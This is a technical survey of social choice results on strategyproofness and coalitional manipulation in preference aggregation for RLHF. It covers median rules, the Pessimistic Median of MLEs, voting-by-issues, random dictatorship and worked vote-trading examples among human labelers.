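*Unimodal Domains, Anti-Exchange Properties, and Coalitional Strategy-Proofness of Voting Rules* (Vannucci, 2019) extends the equivalence from lines to trees and a large class of other networks. The equivalence doesn't hold for every problem that looks one-dimensional, though. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) studies rules that select an interval, as a developer might when setting a minimum and a maximum length. With an odd number of people, median rules are efficient, anonymous and strategyproof. But with two or more people, no rule is efficient, anonymous and group-strategyproof, because people can trade concessions on one endpoint for concessions on the other.

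### Ideal points in several dimensions

In the standard model for several features, each labeler has an ideal point in d-dimensional space and prefers outcomes closer to it, usually by Euclidean distance. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately. It is strategyproof because, once the other reports are fixed, one labeler can only move each coordinate between two neighbouring reports. Her possible outcomes form a box, and reporting honestly gives her the point in the box nearest her ideal.

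Two labelers can both gain by misreporting together. Let Ann's ideal be (1, 0), Bea's (0, 1) and Cal's (0, 0). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), at distance 1 from both Ann and Bea. If Ann and Bea both report (1/2, 1/2), that point becomes the median, and each is now about 0.71 from the outcome. In squared distance, Ann gains more on the first coordinate than she loses on the second, and Bea does the reverse. Cal's distance rises from 0 to about 0.71, and the total distance rises from 2 to about 2.12.

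The pair can make the same deal without being a majority. Among 101 labelers, it works if the other 99 are Cal plus 49 people at (5, 5) and 49 at (−5, −5), because the two blocs of 49 cancel out.

Changing the rule doesn't help much, since few rules are available. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) collects the classical results for the plane, by Kim and Roush and by Peters, van der Stel and Storcken. A new preprint, *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026), covers higher dimensions. These results all concern lies by individuals. *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* (Tang, Yu and Zhao, 2018) settles the question for groups.

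| Result | Setting | If a rule is… | …then it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Roush, 1984 | Plane, odd n | Strategyproof, anonymous, continuous | A coordinate-wise median with n + 1 phantoms |
| Peters and co-authors, 1992 | Plane, odd n | Strategyproof, anonymous, Pareto efficient | A coordinate-wise median with no phantoms |
| Peters and co-authors, 1993 | Plane, odd n | Strategyproof, anonymous, unanimous | A coordinate-wise median with n − 1 phantoms |
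| Jia | Any dimension, n ≥ 3 | Strategyproof, anonymous, unanimous, translation-equivariant, with bounded individual influence | A fixed rank in each coordinate, never the lowest or highest |
| Tang and colleagues | Two or more dimensions | Group-strategyproof, unanimous | A dictatorship |
| Tang and colleagues, with chance | Two or more dimensions | Group-strategyproof, unanimous, translation-equivariant | A lottery over points between two fixed labelers' reports |

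Only the last row allows randomized rules. A unanimous rule picks a point whenever every labeler reports it. A translation-equivariant rule (translation-invariant in some papers) shifts the outcome by the same amount when all reports shift together. Bounded individual influence means one labeler can't push the outcome arbitrarily far while the other reports stay fixed. The axes for the medians and ranks may be rotated, but they must be the same for all reports.

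Jia's theorem needed a new proof because most earlier results in higher dimensions assumed a wider range of preferences. In those models, two labelers with the same ideal point can care about different coordinates, so a proof can treat the coordinates one at a time. With Euclidean distance, the ideal point determines the entire ranking and no axis is special, so the separation into coordinates must itself be proved.

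With two labelers, group resistance forces the outcome onto the line segment between their ideals, since otherwise some point on the segment would be closer to both and they could agree to report it. Lin (2020), in *Nearly Complete Characterization of 2-Agent Deterministic Strategyproof Mechanisms for Single Facility Location*, proves that a deterministic, strategyproof, unanimous, translation-invariant rule must put the outcome on the circle (or sphere) that has this segment as its diameter. The segment and the circle meet only at the two ideals, so the rule is a dictatorship in which one labeler always gets exactly what she wants. Tang and colleagues don't need translation invariance for deterministic rules, and they extend the result to larger groups by combining labelers into blocs and using induction.

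Together, the theorems of Jia and of Tang and colleagues imply that in two or more dimensions, every rule on Jia's list is vulnerable to manipulation by some coalition, because each rule treats labelers alike and is therefore not a dictatorship.

Tang and colleagues cover every strictly convex way of measuring distance, which includes Euclidean distance but not city-block distance, the sum of the differences on each coordinate. Under city-block distance, Ann and Bea each remain exactly 1 away from the outcome after their deal, so they gain nothing. No coalition can manipulate the median in two dimensions under this measure, because some member must lose on the coordinate that moves most, and her gain on the other can't exceed that loss. With three coordinates, a coalition can succeed. Suppose three labelers have ideals (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and two more have (0, 0, 0). The median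 is (0, 0, 0), but if the first three all report (1, 1, 1), the outcome moves there and each one's distance falls from 2 to 1.

### How much a coalition can gain

Tang and colleagues credit Sui's 2015 work with showing that generalised medians in Euclidean space are not group-strategyproof and that a group's incentive to misreport is unbounded. A developer willing to accept small gains from collusion therefore can't count on these rules to keep the gains small. In Ann and Bea's example, multiplying all the coordinates by 100 multiplies their absolute gain by 100.

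Relative gains do have a limit. With an odd number of labelers, no coalition can cut every member's distance from the coordinate-wise median by more than a factor of √d. To show this, take the coordinate that the coalition moves furthest, by an amount D. As in the one-dimensional proof, some member's ideal is at the old median on this coordinate or on the far side of it, at a distance a ≥ 0. She finishes D + a away on that coordinate. Let ρ be her final distance on all the other coordinates combined. None of those moved by more than D, so

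(honest distance)² ≤ a² + (ρ + √(d − 1) · D)² ≤ d · ((D + a)² + ρ²) = d · (final distance)²

where the second step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. With one dimension the factor is 1 and nobody can gain, as before. With two it is √2, which Ann and Bea achieve exactly. With 100 dimensions it is 10, and a coalition of 100 out of 199 labelers can reach it. Reward models often use thousands of features, so this guarantee is too weak to be of much practical use unless the developer first reduces them to a handful.

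### What protection costs in welfare

In this model the natural measure of welfare is the total distance between the outcome and the labelers' ideals, with lower totals being better. Researchers compare a rule's total with the smallest possible one and report the worst ratio over all sets of ideals. On a line, the median achieves the best possible ratio, 1. In the plane with odd n, Goel and Hann-Caruthers find that the coordinate-wise median's ratio is

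√2 · √(n² + 1) / (n + 1)

which is about 1.12 for three labelers and approaches 1.41 as n grows.

Researchers had long used an upper bound of √d for higher dimensions, which is weak when there are many features. In *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in R^d*, Gravin and Jia (2025) replaced it with √(6√3 − 8), just under 1.55, in any number of dimensions, and gave examples that come close to this value when d is large. Jia then proved that with at least three labelers, no anonymous, deterministic strategyproof rule has a better worst-case ratio than the coordinate-wise median. Treating labelers unequally can help slightly in small groups. With four labelers and at least three dimensions, counting one person's report twice gives a ratio of 1.41, while the ordinary median's is at least 1.49. In any fixed dimension, this advantage disappears as the number of labelers grows.

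Group-strategyproof rules do far worse. Tang and colleagues show that the best ratio without chance is n − 1, which is what a dictatorship gives when everyone except the dictator agrees. With chance, the best ratio is between n/2 − 1 and n/2, assuming translation invariance. Tossing a coin to choose between the ideals of two fixed labelers guarantees n/2. This rule resists coalitions because the two labelers' distances from any outcome add up to at least the distance between their ideals, so no outcome can be better for both of them than the coin toss.

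| Rule, with 101 labelers | Resists | Worst ratio to the smallest total distance |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median, plane | Individuals | 1.40 |
| Coordinate-wise median, any dimension | Individuals | Below 1.55 |
| Best lottery, two or more dimensions | Groups | Between 49.5 and 50.5 |
| Dictatorship, two or more dimensions | Groups | 100 |

One could also drop exact strategyproofness and choose the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's ideals. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, show that a single person can then gain by lying, and that in the worst configurations the factor by which they gain has no upper limit. They find a limit for large populations with ideals drawn from a smooth distribution. They also restate an older result that no colluding minority can move the geometric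 median wherever it likes. A coalition could still profit from moving it a short distance.

### Coalitions when the outcome is a lottery

A trained policy is a lottery over responses, so we need to define when a coalition member prefers one lottery to another. Tang and colleagues assume that members prefer a lower expected distance from their ideal, so a coalition succeeds if it lowers this distance for every member. Under this definition, a coalition can manipulate a rule that chooses one of three labelers at random. Suppose the labelers' ideals form a triangle with sides of length 1. If they all report honestly, each has an expected distance of 2/3. If they all report the centre of the triangle instead, the outcome is certain to be about 0.58 from each ideal.

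A weaker definition of group-strategyproofness uses only rankings. A coalition succeeds if every member prefers the new lottery for *every* set of utilities consistent with her ranking, which requires that her favourite response not become less likely. Random dictatorship with equal odds satisfies this definition, provided that everyone has a single favourite. A coalition of c out of n people controls c/n of the probability, and honest reports already put all of it on the members' favourites. The coalition can't make one member's favourite more likely without making another's less likely, so it can't change the lottery in a way that every member is sure to prefer.

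Under the strictest definition, a coalition succeeds if its members gain for *some* utilities consistent with their rankings. Random dictatorship fails this definition, as the earlier example of ten labelers with a shared compromise showed. For RLHF, expected utility seems the most relevant standard, because labelers considering a deal presumably know how much they like the compromise. A proof that relies on the cautious definition would not cover those deals.

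### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy, instead of using a reward model to give each response a single score. Without the penalty for moving away from the base model, this policy follows the **maximal lottery** rule, a voting rule that Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend for alignment in the paper that supplied the colour example. If one response beats each of the others in a majority vote, the rule picks it with certainty.

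Maximal lotteries aren't strategyproof, and therefore can't be group-strategyproof either. Suppose three labelers rank short, medium and long answers as follows:

- Ann: short, medium, long
- Bea: medium, short, long
- Cal: long, medium, short

Medium beats both alternatives by two votes to one, so it wins with probability 1. If Ann instead reports the ranking short, long, medium, then long beats medium, medium beats short and short beats long, and the maximal lottery gives each a probability of one third. If Ann values short at 1, medium at u and long at 0, her expected utility changes from u to (1 + u)/3, so she gains whenever u is below 1/2. A sufficiently small penalty for deviating from the base model doesn't remove her incentive, since it only slightly changes the policies that result from her true and false reports.

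All three true rankings in this example are single-peaked, but Ann's false one isn't, because it puts medium last. If the training system accepted only single-peaked rankings, an odd number of labelers would always produce a majority winner, namely the median labeler's favourite. The maximal lottery would then coincide with the median rule and resist every coalition. More generally, a coalition can't replace one majority winner with another that all its members prefer. The majority that preferred the old winner would consist entirely of outsiders, whose unchanged votes would still defeat the new one. A developer who wants this protection has to prevent cycles in the reports, which is hard when labelers can answer each comparison however they like.

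### What carries over to linear utilities

In the linear model, a labeler always wants to go further in the direction of her weights, so she has no finite ideal point. The characterisations by Kim and Roush, Peters et al., Jia, and Tang et al. therefore don't apply directly. The ratio of 1.55 doesn't either, because it concerns total distance. For average utility, the 1/k bound from the previous section shows that strategyproof rules can do much worse. The median algorithm proposed for RLHF takes medians of learned weights and then optimizes a policy for the result. Because of this second step, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof against individuals.

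The equivalence for at most three possible outcomes does carry over, because it holds for all preferences. Moulin's medians also carry over in a useful special case. Suppose there are only two features, such as helpfulness and caution, and the developer considers only policies on the frontier, where more of one means less of the other. Mixing two policies is always possible, so the frontier bulges outwards or is straight. If h is the amount of helpfulness and g(h) the most caution compatible with it, a labeler with weights θ₁ and θ₂ gets utility

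θ₁ · h + θ₂ · g(h)

along the frontier. When both weights are positive, this function is concave and so has a single peak, apart from possible ties. When only one is positive, utility rises all the way to one end. Linear utilities are thus single-peaked along the frontier for everyone who likes at least one of the two features.

The developer can then find each labeler's favourite point on the frontier and train the policy at the median. If the frontier is a quarter circle and three labelers have weights (3, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 4), the median labeler is the one with equal weights, and the policy scores about 0.71 on both features. No coalition can improve on this for all its members. The rule doesn't account for how strongly each labeler feels, so it won't generally maximise average utility, but it is neither dictatorial nor random. With three features, the frontier becomes a surface with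 no natural order for defining a median, and labelers can again trade concessions on one feature for gains on another.

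## Learning rules that no single labeler can manipulate

Two proposals split training into many small votes, so they do not need to place labelers in a single order. One uses a vote on each feature, and the other uses a vote on each choice the model will face.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues call their algorithm the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that would make a labeler's answers most probable. With k labelers, d features and n comparisons per labeler, the algorithm has five steps:

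1. Fit a separate weight vector θ̂ᵢ to each labeler's comparisons.
2. Draw a confidence set around each estimate, containing every weight vector θ with ‖θ̂ᵢ − θ‖ ≤ f, where f is roughly √((d + log(k/δ))/n). With probability at least 1 − δ, every labeler's reported weights lie inside her set.
3. Pick one vector from each set and take their coordinate-wise median. Collect all the medians that can arise in this way.
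4. Score each policy by its average utility under whichever of those medians is worst for it.
5. Output the policy with the best score.

The distance in step 2 depends on which comparisons the labeler saw. The length of a vector v is √(vᵀΣᵢv), where Σᵢ is the average of xxᵀ over her comparisons and x is the difference in features between the two responses in a comparison. This makes the set an ellipsoid that is wide in directions her comparisons hardly tested.

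Suppose policies can set a single feature anywhere from −1 to 1, and three labelers have estimated weights of −1, 0.5 and 2 on it. If each estimate is accurate to within 0.3, the median weight could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, so the algorithm sets the feature to 1. If each estimate is only accurate to within 0.6, the median could be anywhere from −0.1 to 1.1. Any setting other than 0 could then do harm, so the algorithm chooses 0.

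### How the hyperrectangle assumption turns training into votes

The guarantees require that the average features of the available policies fill a hyperrectangle, a d-dimensional box. For example, if each average feature ranges from −1 to 1, some policy must exist for every combination of values in that range. The developer can therefore adjust each feature without affecting the others.

In a box, the best policy for any set of weights sets each feature to 1 if its weight is positive and to −1 if its weight is negative, regardless of the weight's size. With an odd number of labelers, the median weight is positive exactly when most labelers' weights are positive. If the developer knows the reported weights exactly, training therefore amounts to a majority vote on the sign of each feature.

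A labeler can't gain by lying in such a vote. If the majority agrees with her on a feature, a false report can only hurt her. If it disagrees, the median has the wrong sign for her, and she can't change that with any report. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because each vote has only two outcomes and each labeler's utility is a sum over features.

The assumption is demanding, since thoroughness and brevity, for example, usually conflict. Without a box, the sizes of the weights matter again. Suppose the available policies form a disc of radius 1, so the best policy for the median weights points in their direction. Two labelers have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and a third has (0.5, 1). If all three report honestly, the median is (1, 1), which gives the third labeler a utility of 1.06. If she instead reports (0.5, 2), the median becomes (1, 2), which has the same direction as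 her true weights, and her utility rises to 1.12.

### How much a labeler can still gain

When the developer must estimate the weights from noisy answers, an honest labeler's estimate may have the wrong sign, or her confidence set may include both signs. She can reduce this risk by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gain from lying ≤ const · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

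Here κᵢ is the largest value of √(zᵀΣᵢ⁻¹z) over all available policies, where z is a policy's average feature vector. It is large when some policy relies on features that labeler i's comparisons barely tested. She can't affect κᵢ, because it depends on the pairs she receives and not on her answers. Bounds on welfare usually require good data only about the best policy, but this bound requires good data about every policy, since lies could cause any of them to be chosen.

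The constant includes a factor of about e^(BL), where B is the maximum length of a weight vector and L is the maximum length of a feature vector. If BL is 5, that factor is about 150. Labelers who feel strongly give the same answer almost every time, which reveals little about how large their weights are.

The bound in the March 2025 preprint can also fail. Its proof treats the features as separate votes even when the weights are uncertain, but an ellipsoid links them. Suppose there are two features and each confidence set is a disc of radius 0.1:

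- Ann's true weights are (0, 1), and honest answers lead to that estimate.
- Bea's estimate is (0.09, 0.09).
- Cal's estimate is (−1, −1).

Cal is lowest on both features, so each median is the lower of Ann's and Bea's weights. If Ann is honest, the possible medians include (0, −0.01) and (0, 0.19), so a policy that moves the second feature either way has a negative worst case. So does a policy that moves only the first. The algorithm therefore leaves both features at 0, so Ann gains nothing.

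If Ann instead answers as though her weights were (1, 1), the possible medians are exactly Bea's disc. Setting both features to 1 now has the best available worst-case score, 0.18 − 0.14 = 0.04, and Ann gets a utility of 1. More data doesn't remove this gain, because the theorem allows the other labelers' data to be anything, so Bea's estimate could shrink along with the discs and Ann would still gain 1.

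The developer can restore a guarantee by giving each labeler a separate interval for each feature, so that the algorithm decides each feature on its own. Lying about a feature can then help a labeler only if her honest interval includes zero, in which case the feature is worth no more to her than the interval's width. Her total gain from lying is therefore at most the sum of her intervals' widths, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This bound can be larger than the published one by a factor of about √d, so the developer needs more comparisons when there are many features.

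### Whether welfare approaches the optimum

Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how far average utility falls short of the best possible when everyone is honest:

shortfall ≤ const · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + const · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

κ* is defined like κᵢ, but it uses only the features of the welfare-maximising policy and takes the largest value over labelers. The second term covers errors in estimating the weights. It grows with k, so if the developer doubles the number of labelers, each must answer about four times as many comparisons to keep the term constant. The growth with k may be an artefact of the proof, which adds up the errors of all k labelers, even though the median weight on any one feature can't move further than the largest change in a single labeler's weight.

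The first term covers the difference between the median and the mean. According to the preprint, it shrinks to zero as the number of labelers grows. This is true if weights are distributed symmetrically, but it can fail if they are skewed. Suppose 90% of labelers give a feature a weight of −1 and 10% give it +20. The median is −1, but the mean is +1.1. The algorithm sets the feature to −1, for an average utility of −1.1, while the best policy sets it to 1 and achieves +1.1. The shortfall is 2.2, and it does not shrink as more labelers join in the same proportions.

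The error comes from a lemma that the median approaches the mean for any sub-Gaussian distribution, a class that includes every distribution with a limited range. Its proof assumes that far fewer than half the labelers lie more than a given distance from the mean on either side. Here 90% lie more than two units below the mean. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, Kleine Buening and colleagues repeat the convergence claim and give conditions only on policy coverage, not on symmetry.

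Because only signs matter in a box, it is enough for the mean and median to have the same sign on every feature, even without perfect symmetry. When their signs differ on a feature, the loss from that feature is at most two standard deviations of its weights, since by a standard inequality a mean and a median are never more than one standard deviation apart.

No exactly strategyproof rule could fix the skewed case. With a single feature and the other reports held fixed, every labeler with a positive weight wants the highest setting her report can produce, so a strategyproof rule must give the same result for a weight of +1 as for +20. Suppose the 10% in the population above had a weight of +1 instead. The best setting would change from 1 to −1, but the rule would have to choose the same setting for both populations, so it would fall short by at least 0.92 in one of them.

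A vote on signs protects the majority from a minority that exaggerates, but it also ignores a minority that truthfully reports a strong need, like the poorer students in the Pell Grant example.

### Voting on choices instead of features

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) keeps the linear utilities but drops the box. It describes deployment as a series of queries, each with a prompt and two candidate responses. Let α be the features of the first response minus those of the second. A model with weights θ picks the first response with probability σ(α · θ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the Bradley-Terry formula.

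They summarize a model by its **impact vector**:

ψ(θ) = average over deployment queries of α · (σ(α · θ) − ½)

Labeler i's average utility, measured relative to tossing a coin on every query, is θᵢ · ψ(θ). Two models with the same impact vector are therefore equally good for every labeler, even if they answer individual queries differently.

Each query adds its α, multiplied by a number between −½ and ½, to the impact. The possible totals form a zonotope, a convex shape with flat sides that is symmetric about zero. If the two responses in every query differ on only one feature, the zonotope is a box. Every point strictly inside the zonotope is the impact of some set of model weights. Reaching the edge requires a model that chooses between responses with certainty, which happens only in the limit as the weights grow without bound.

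In a **voting-by-issues** rule, each labeler's reported weights determine how she votes on each query. The developer may use any method to turn the votes into a probability for each response, as long as an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely and a unanimous vote always wins. Simple majority qualifies, and so does requiring two thirds for some queries but not for others.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that all these rules are strategyproof. A labeler's utility is a sum over queries, and her vote on a query affects only that query's term. Reporting her weights honestly gives her the vote she wants on every query. Exaggerating has no effect because the rule uses only the direction of her preference. Unlike the median algorithm, this approach works when features conflict. It assumes that the developer can read each labeler's reported weights without error and knows which queries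 users will send. Labelers who act together can still trade votes across queries.

### Random dictatorship as a single model

Random dictatorship is a voting-by-issues rule in which a response's probability equals its share of the votes, weighted by each labeler's fixed probability of being drawn. A developer can implement it directly by training one model per labeler and drawing one at random for each query. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a single model can give each labeler the same average utility as this lottery if the lottery's impact lies strictly inside the zonotope, and can otherwise come as close as the developer likes.

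Suppose there are three equally common queries, and Ann now has weights (3, −1), Bea has (−1, 3) and Cal has (−1, −1). In the table, "first" means the first response in the query.

| α | Ann | Bea | Cal | Majority | Random dictatorship: chance of first | Single model: chance of first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | First | Second | Second | Second | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | Second | First | Second | Second | 1/3 | 1/2 |
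| (1, 1) | First | First | Second | First | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The majority votes against more of either feature alone, but in favour of more of both. No single set of weights would produce those answers. A model that chooses at random with equal probability on every query gives each labeler the same average utility as majority voting or random dictatorship, and all three have an impact of zero. A model that always picked the first response would do better by 0.22 on average, but would leave Cal worse off.

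Random dictatorship can do even worse. For any odds of picking each labeler, Wojtowicz and colleagues construct preferences under which it achieves an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. In a version with ten labelers, each policy has two features, each ranging from −1 to 1. One labeler has weights (9.1, 8.9) and the other nine have (−0.9, −1.1). Setting the first feature to 1 and the second to −1 would give everyone a utility of 0.2. No labeler would choose that policy as dictator, because the one wants both features high and the nine want both low. If each labeler is equally likely to be dictator, the nine gain 1.6 each on average and the one loses 14.4, so average utility is zero.

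The earlier guarantee that random dictatorship achieves at least 1/k of the best welfare doesn't apply here, because it assumed utilities that are never negative. These utilities are measured from a coin toss and can be negative. If we instead measure each labeler's utility from her worst policy, no utility is negative, and the averages rise to 3.8 for the best policy and 3.6 for random dictatorship. Random dictatorship then achieves about 95% of the best welfare, although the policies and preferences are the same. The absolute loss is 0.2 per labeler wherever we set zero.

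That loss is small when labelers have similar weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues bound it by the width of the zonotope times the labelers' average distance from the welfare-weighted mean. On four datasets of human choices, they find only limited losses from random dictatorship.

### When pooled RLHF resists lying

Siththaranjan and colleagues concluded from the Borda result that standard RLHF rewards misreporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that RLHF on pooled labels, with no record of who gave them, becomes strategyproof in a certain limit. Both conclusions start from the averaging property of the best fit. In Borda's case, predicted and actual choices match on average for each response. In general, the average is weighted by the feature differences α:

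average of α · σ(α · θ̂) = average of α · (share of labelers choosing the first response)

If deployment uses the same mix of queries as training and the model samples its answers with probability σ(α · θ̂), the left side determines the impact. The model is then as good for every labeler as a procedure that answers each query by drawing a labeler at random and copying her choice. If labelers always choose the response they prefer, this procedure is a voting-by-issues rule. If each labeler also has the same share of the labels on every query, it is a random dictatorship.

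The colour example shows what happens when these conditions fail. All five labelers answer without noise, and the arrows show the effect of one blue supporter falsely ranking red last.

| How the developer uses the rewards | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws a random pair of colours and samples between them | 47% → 40% | 40% → 40% | 13% → 20% |
| Samples between red and blue only | 58% → 50% | 42% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
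| Draws a random pair and always takes the higher reward | 67% → 50% | 33% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| Trains a policy over all three colours with β = 5 | 82% → 50% | 18% → 50% | 0% → 1% |

The first row meets the theorem's conditions and gives the same probabilities as randomized Borda, so lying leaves the labeler worse off. In the second row, the policy is still random, but the deployment queries no longer match the training pairs, and this mismatch alone means that lying benefits the labeler. In the third row, the queries match, but the policy no longer samples (a tie counts as half for each colour). Standard RLHF departs from the theorem's conditions in both ways.

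Noisy answers create a different incentive, which is to exaggerate the strength of one's preferences. If a labeler who values one response at 1 more than another answers as if the difference were 3, her chance of choosing it rises from 73% to 95%. If she is one of ten equally weighted labelers and this is the only query, she raises the trained model's probability of that response by about 2 percentage points. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, with the other conditions in place, multiplying one's true weights by a larger number always helps, so no misreport is optimal. This manipulation is mild, since she never reverses a preference and only answers more consistently than her feelings warrant.

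The same paper bounds the distance between the noisy result and random dictatorship by the average length of α multiplied by the labelers' average value of e^(−ηm), where η measures how consistently labelers answer and m is the smallest utility difference a labeler sees in any query. The exponential is below 1% when ηm is 5, but about 90% when ηm is 0.1. Because m is the smallest difference, one near-tie among a labeler's queries is enough to weaken the guarantee for her.

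For chatbots, the Borda result is probably the better guide, because developers push the policy towards high rewards and a chatbot writes its own responses instead of choosing between two from the training mix. That mismatch can also reduce welfare. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* attributes the most severe losses under RLHF with clipped rewards to a difference between the responses that labelers compare and those the base policy produces. The strategyproof limit is more relevant to systems that choose between given options, such as one that decides which of two patients should receive a kidney. A developer of such a system could keep the training and deployment queries alike and let the model sample its answers. Replacing each pair's labels with the majority answer before fitting would turn the rule into majority voting on each query.

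## Counterexamples: how coalitions defeat rules that individuals cannot

The median algorithm and the voting-by-issues rules decide each feature or query separately, so two labelers can trade votes, each conceding the question she cares less about. The example below is original to this report.

### A trade between two labelers

A policy can set two features, humour and detail, anywhere from −1 to 1. Ann's weights are (3, −1), so she strongly wants humour and mildly dislikes detail. Bea's are (−1, 3), and Cal, who strongly dislikes both, has (−4, −4). The developer knows the reported weights exactly, so the median algorithm amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Ann and Bea consider a joint lie in which each pretends to like the feature she mildly dislikes.

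| Ann reports | Bea reports | Policy | Ann | Bea | Cal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1), honest | (−1, 3), honest | (−1, −1) | −2 | −2 | 8 | 4 |
| (3, 1), false | (−1, 3), honest | (−1, 1) | −4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, −1), honest | (1, 3), false | (1, −1) | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1), false | (1, 3), false | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | −8 | −4 |

If Ann and Bea both lie, each gains 4 and Cal loses 16, so total utility falls from its highest possible value to its lowest. Neither can gain by lying alone. If only Ann lies, Bea gets the detail she wants and Ann gets nothing in return, so Ann's utility falls from −2 to −4. If Bea lies as agreed, Ann does better by being honest, which gives her 4 instead of 2. Ann and Bea therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in which lying is the cooperative move.

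Random dictatorship with equal odds shrinks every utility in the table to a third of its size, because each feature's average setting is −1/3 when everyone is honest and 1/3 after the deal, instead of −1 and 1. The deal raises Ann's and Bea's utilities from −2/3 to 2/3 each and lowers Cal's from 8/3 to −8/3.

In a larger pool, the gain from trading votes depends on how the others vote under the median rule, but not under random dictatorship. With 101 labelers, the median rule gives Ann and Bea their full gain of 4 only if the other 99 split 49 for and 50 against each feature. If the split is that close on humour but not on detail, Ann gains 6 and Bea loses 2. If the others' views are like independent coin tosses, each feature has about an 8% chance of such a split, and each trader expects to gain about 0.32. If opinion leans two to one in either direction, the expected gain drops to roughly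 0.001. Under random dictatorship it is always 4/101, or about 0.04. Traders therefore expect to gain less under the median rule than under random dictatorship when most labelers agree, but more when labelers are evenly divided.

### More comparisons don't prevent the trade

Kleine Buening and colleagues' bound for a single labeler shrinks as she answers more comparisons, but Ann and Bea's gain doesn't, because the table already assumes that the developer knows every reported weight exactly. More comparisons only make the developer more confident that Ann gives detail a weight of 1, as she pretends to.

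A shortage of data can stop the lies in the table from working. Suppose every weight is uncertain by 2 in either direction. The cautious algorithm then leaves both features at 0, whether Ann and Bea answer honestly or tell those lies. But if both report (3, 3), the policy moves to (1, 1) and each of them gets 2.

### Counting the votes differently

A developer might try to stop these trades by counting votes another way. *Voting by Committees* (Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou, 1991) covers votes on several yes-or-no issues where every combination of decisions is possible and preferences are separable. It shows that a rule is strategyproof exactly when each issue has its own list of winning coalitions and passes if one of them supports it, with extra supporters never turning a win into a loss. Majority voting, a two-thirds threshold and a dictatorship all fit this description.

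Among these rules, only dictatorships resist coalitions when there are at least two features and labelers can have any weights. The argument generalises Ann and Bea's trade. A group "wins" on a feature if it gets its way when everyone else wants the opposite.

1. Suppose some group wins on humour but the remaining labelers win on detail. Everyone has then lost on one feature. If each labeler cares mainly about the one she lost, they would all like to reverse both decisions, and they can do so by voting unanimously. A rule that resists coalitions must therefore have the same winning groups on both features, whether a group wants more of a feature or less.
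2. Take a winning group with as few members as possible, and suppose it has at least two, including Ann. Let Ann be the only labeler who wants more humour, and let the rest of her group be the only ones who want more detail. Neither side is big enough to win, so both requests fail.
3. If all of them care mainly about the request that failed, they can agree to ask for more of both. Together they win on both features, and every member gains.
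4. The smallest winning group must therefore have one member, and she gets her way on every feature whatever the others want.

These trades work only when labelers care about the features unequally. If Ann's weights were (1, −1) and Bea's (−1, 1), each would lose as much from the trade as she gained. The argument also covers only rules that settle each feature one way or the other. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has fully described the strategyproof rules for people who compare lotteries by expected utility. Some randomized rule might do better against coalitions, although random dictatorship doesn't.

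### When the trade does good

The trade in the table is harmful because Cal's preferences are so strong. Suppose his weights are (−1, −1) instead. Honest reports still lead to the policy (−1, −1), which now gives Ann and Bea −2 each and Cal 2, for a total of −2. The trade that did the most damage before now leads to the best available policy, which gives Ann and Bea 2 each and Cal −2, for a total of 2.

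More generally, let Ann's weights be (a, −b), Bea's (−b, a) and Cal's (−c, −c), where a, b and c are positive. The trade benefits Ann and Bea whenever a > b, but it raises total welfare only if a − b > c. The median rule's outcome doesn't depend on the size of c, so the rule allows both trades that raise total welfare and trades that lower it. A rule that blocked every coalition would prevent both kinds of trade.

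With three features, honest majority voting can produce a policy that nobody wants. Suppose three labelers have weights (3, −1, −1), (−1, 3, −1) and (−1, −1, 3). Two of the three oppose each feature, so the policy is (−1, −1, −1) and everyone's utility is −1. The opposite policy, (1, 1, 1), would give everyone 1. This can happen because three majorities need not have a member in common. It can't happen with two features and an odd number of labelers, because any two majorities share at least one member, who gets her way on both features.

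No other voting threshold solves this. With three or more yes-or-no features, dictatorships are the only strategyproof rules that are Pareto efficient. Benoît and Kornhauser (2010), in *Only a dictatorship is efficient*, similarly found that elections that fill several seats by separate votes are efficient only under extreme conditions.

In the three-feature example, the coalition that "manipulates" the rule could include every labeler, so blocking it would protect nobody. The case against blocking is weaker for small coalitions, because the labelers outside them may lose more than the members gain.

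### What happens when everybody trades

Political scientists have debated this for decades as logrolling, or vote trading. In 1962 James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended it as a way for legislators to win on the issues that matter most to them. Riker and Brams replied in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973) that the traders gain but may harm everyone else.

A well-known example of vote trading has three voters and six proposals, all of which pass if everyone votes honestly. The voters then trade votes in pairs, and each trade defeats two proposals. Casella and Macé (2020) work through the steps in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*

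| Stage | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest voting | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After voters 2 and 3 trade | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After voters 1 and 2 trade | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| After voters 1 and 3 trade | 0 | 0 | 0 |

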